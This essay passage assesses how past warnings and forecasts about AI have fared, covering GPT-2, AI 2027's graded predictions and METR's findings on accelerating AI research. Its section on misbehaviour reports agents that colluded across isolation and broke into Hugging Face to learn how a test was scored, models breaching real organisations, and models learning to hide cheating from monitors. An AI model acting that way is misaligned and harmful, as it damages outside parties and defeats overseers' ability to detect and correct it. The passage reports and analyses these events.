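Individual participants did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, so this result is weaker support than it seems for the optimists' habit of assuming that the world will carry on. The rule would also have scored well on questions about a pandemic in every year from 2010 to 2019. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent.

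## How warnings and forecasts about AI have fared

The most relevant past cases are warnings and forecasts about AI itself, and critics think their record is already bad. At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". His complaint is fair only if somebody had predicted that those particular systems would end the world.

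### Alarms about particular systems and dates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write a passable page of text, but published only a small version of it, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abuse and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full program in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Little harm followed the full release either, so the worry about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm. People now cite it as an early false prophecy of doom, although the harms OpenAI named fell far short of catastrophe.

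Eliezer Yudkowsky helped set an early date that proved badly wrong. In about 2001 the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded, guessed that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The forecast was hopeful, since the institute wanted to build such a system. Yudkowsky later became far more worried and less willing to give dates. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody has built one yet, so the claim has not failed, but critics can fairly complain that it has no deadline.

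In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but did not say that the next system would cause this. No company paused, and much stronger systems followed without a catastrophe, which refutes no forecast in the letter. But anyone who wants an immediate pause must think the danger of the next few months is great enough to justify stopping, and the absence of a catastrophe in those months counts slightly against that view.

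Some proposals set the threshold for danger too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations as possible existential risks if their goals were seriously wrong. By one estimate, Meta had already let anyone download a model above the lower limit. Critics also say that the protest group Stop AI once warned of extinction from every model trained with more than 10^23 operations and demanded their deletion. If they are right, this is the clearest false alarm, but the warning is no longer on the group's website.

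A campaigner for AI safety who kept hearing the accusation asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. The campaigner judged that none of the replies contained one. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the campaigner's views. The campaigner also conceded that the accusation will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035.

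| Alarm | What it claimed | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | Its own AI surpasses people, probably by 2010 | Wrong |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, abuse and spam | Apparently a false alarm |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Companies should stop for six months | No dated forecast to score |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Superhuman AI would probably kill everyone | Open |
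| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| The Future Society, 2023 | Models above 10^23 operations might pose an existential risk | Lower limit too low |

AI-specific alarms therefore have a better record than Roose's remark suggests, mainly because few of them included predictions that could have failed by now. Such a record is a defense against the charge of crying wolf, but not a reason to trust the people who raised the alarms.

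### Forecasts of how fast AI would improve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, has twice described the coming years in detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his first attempt, in 2021, reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. One of its misses concerned harm, because the flood of AI propaganda he feared "failed to materialize". (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked with Kokotajlo on the second attempt, so he is not a neutral judge.)

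In that second attempt, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI agents that speed up AI research until superhuman systems emerge during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year but that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen after it.

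The AI Futures Project checked its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared the actual change in each measure with the change forecast in the scenario, and concluded that progress was running at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. At that rate, the events of one scenario year would take about eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
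| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85 percent, up from 72 | 74.5 percent |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent is a rough figure that depends on how the predictions are averaged. The team averaged by category, which gave results between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it thought less informative about what AI can do. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, the pace was either 104 or 66 percent of the forecast, depending on whether it is compared with the team's own model or with the graph published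 with the scenario, which contained an error and did not match that model. Forecasters who grade their own work can make such choices in their own favor, though here the team chose an averaging method that made its forecasts look worse.

The team moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers that AGI would take longer than the scenario suggested. That same month, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July the team revised its 65 percent figure to "more like 75%", and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again.

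A much larger change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

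In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which would put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They all now expect that 2027 is when there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's median date for this had been about 2030.

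This evidence has serious gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same 80 percent share would mean that AI speeds up progress by only about a quarter.

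Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure and releasing richer data, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but such impressions are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

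Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and thinks it may well kill everyone, was less impressed than Lifland and his colleagues were. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, worries that some people are overreacting, and argues that most of the news was available months earlier. A forecast was never very firm if it moved by about three years largely because of one report, most of whose best evidence is secret.

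Even so, the surprise counts against the common suspicion that people who issue warnings habitually exaggerate. If they did, they should have expected more acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another worried researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

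Forecasters outside this circle have also tended to expect too little. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts on AI, reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports errors in both directions in a survey of people who follow the field. They expected a score of 88 percent on the coding test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81 percent, but their forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was only about half the true figure.

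Two other scorecards are similarly mixed. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind.

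None of these forecasts measures danger. Fast progress leaves people less time to find and correct faults, but it doesn't show how many faults there will be or how bad they will be.

### Predictions that AI systems would misbehave

Researchers worried about AI have long predicted that systems trained to earn a high score would find unintended ways to earn it. In a harmless 2016 case, a program OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. These researchers feared that more capable systems would do the same kind of thing with real computers.

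In August 2026 METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, documented agents acting beyond their authority on real systems, and the developers published reports of their own. In the best-known case, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim had been to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

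*AI 2027* was too hopeful about how AI systems would behave. It expected that by late 2025 those in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In its grading of the forecast, AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would have been if the sceptics were right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day escape human control, and that such incidents were 90 percent likely to have happened by now if that danger is real. Her estimate of the danger should rise to 14 percent if she thinks the incidents were 60 percent likely even without it, but to 50 percent if she thinks they were only 10 percent likely without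 it.

Many sceptics would choose a figure close to the 60. Programmers have known for years that such systems exploit loopholes, and one can expect this without a theory of machine takeover. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that machines did not evolve and so have no survival instinct to make them dominate others. An attack aimed at a test score fits that view well enough. The incidents are harder to reconcile with the belief that AI is a tool that does only what its users ask, because no user asked for a break-in at an outside company. Hardly any sceptics wrote down a probability beforehand, though, so every likelihood ratio here is partly a guess made with hindsight.

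Some people who warn about AI predict that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If misbehaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be at least some evidence of safety. Anyone who would have explained a year without incidents by saying that the systems were hiding their intentions can't treat a year of incidents as strong confirmation of the danger.

Optimists can read the same events as people correcting their mistakes. The break-ins did limited damage, investigators published what had happened, and companies tightened their controls. OpenAI later withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because of what Mowshowitz's *AI #188* calls "alignment failures", meaning the model did not reliably do what its developers intended. On this reading, people noticed the harm while it was small and survived it, as they did with most of the problems behind the old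 forecasts of doom.

This is partly true, but the details are less reassuring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests caught the fault before the public release, but the repairs made that summer had not prevented the fault from appearing in a new model.

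Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, finds the Hugging Face attack worrying. According to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says the two main escalations missing were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take over completely.

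Those two missing pieces are most of what the sceptics deny. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate in an attack nobody ordered, but much weaker evidence that they will come to want power over people. An agent could still take control of its test without wanting power for its own sake, if that were the surest way to a high score.

Christiano's more troubling claim is that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If this is common, recorded incidents could fall either because developers' fixes are working or because the cheating has become harder to see. Developers could tell the difference by building tests in which they already know that a model has cheated, then checking how often their monitors detect it.

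### Warnings that have not come due

Most forecasts of human extinction from AI can't yet be counted as failures or successes. Many have no date, and most of the dated ones won't be resolved for years, including Hubinger's forecast, which covers the next decade.

A few recent warnings can be checked much sooner. In November 2026 Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, put at "maybe 20%" the chance that AI with the wrong goals will make ordinary life impossible within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through the wars and engineered diseases that might come with it.

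In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) thinks such statements persuade so few people because their calm tone makes them hard to believe. Most people who saw a serious chance of extinction next year would be frantic, and he finds the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe. He deliberately leaves aside whether the forecasts are true. A forecaster's calm might be a reason to doubt his sincerity, but being frantic would not make his forecast more likely to be right.

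Shlegeris's figure is useful because it can be tested, though slowly. If he repeated the forecast every year and the figure were right each time, the chance of ten uneventful years in a row would be only about 11 percent. After such a decade, sceptics could cite a numerical forecast that had failed.
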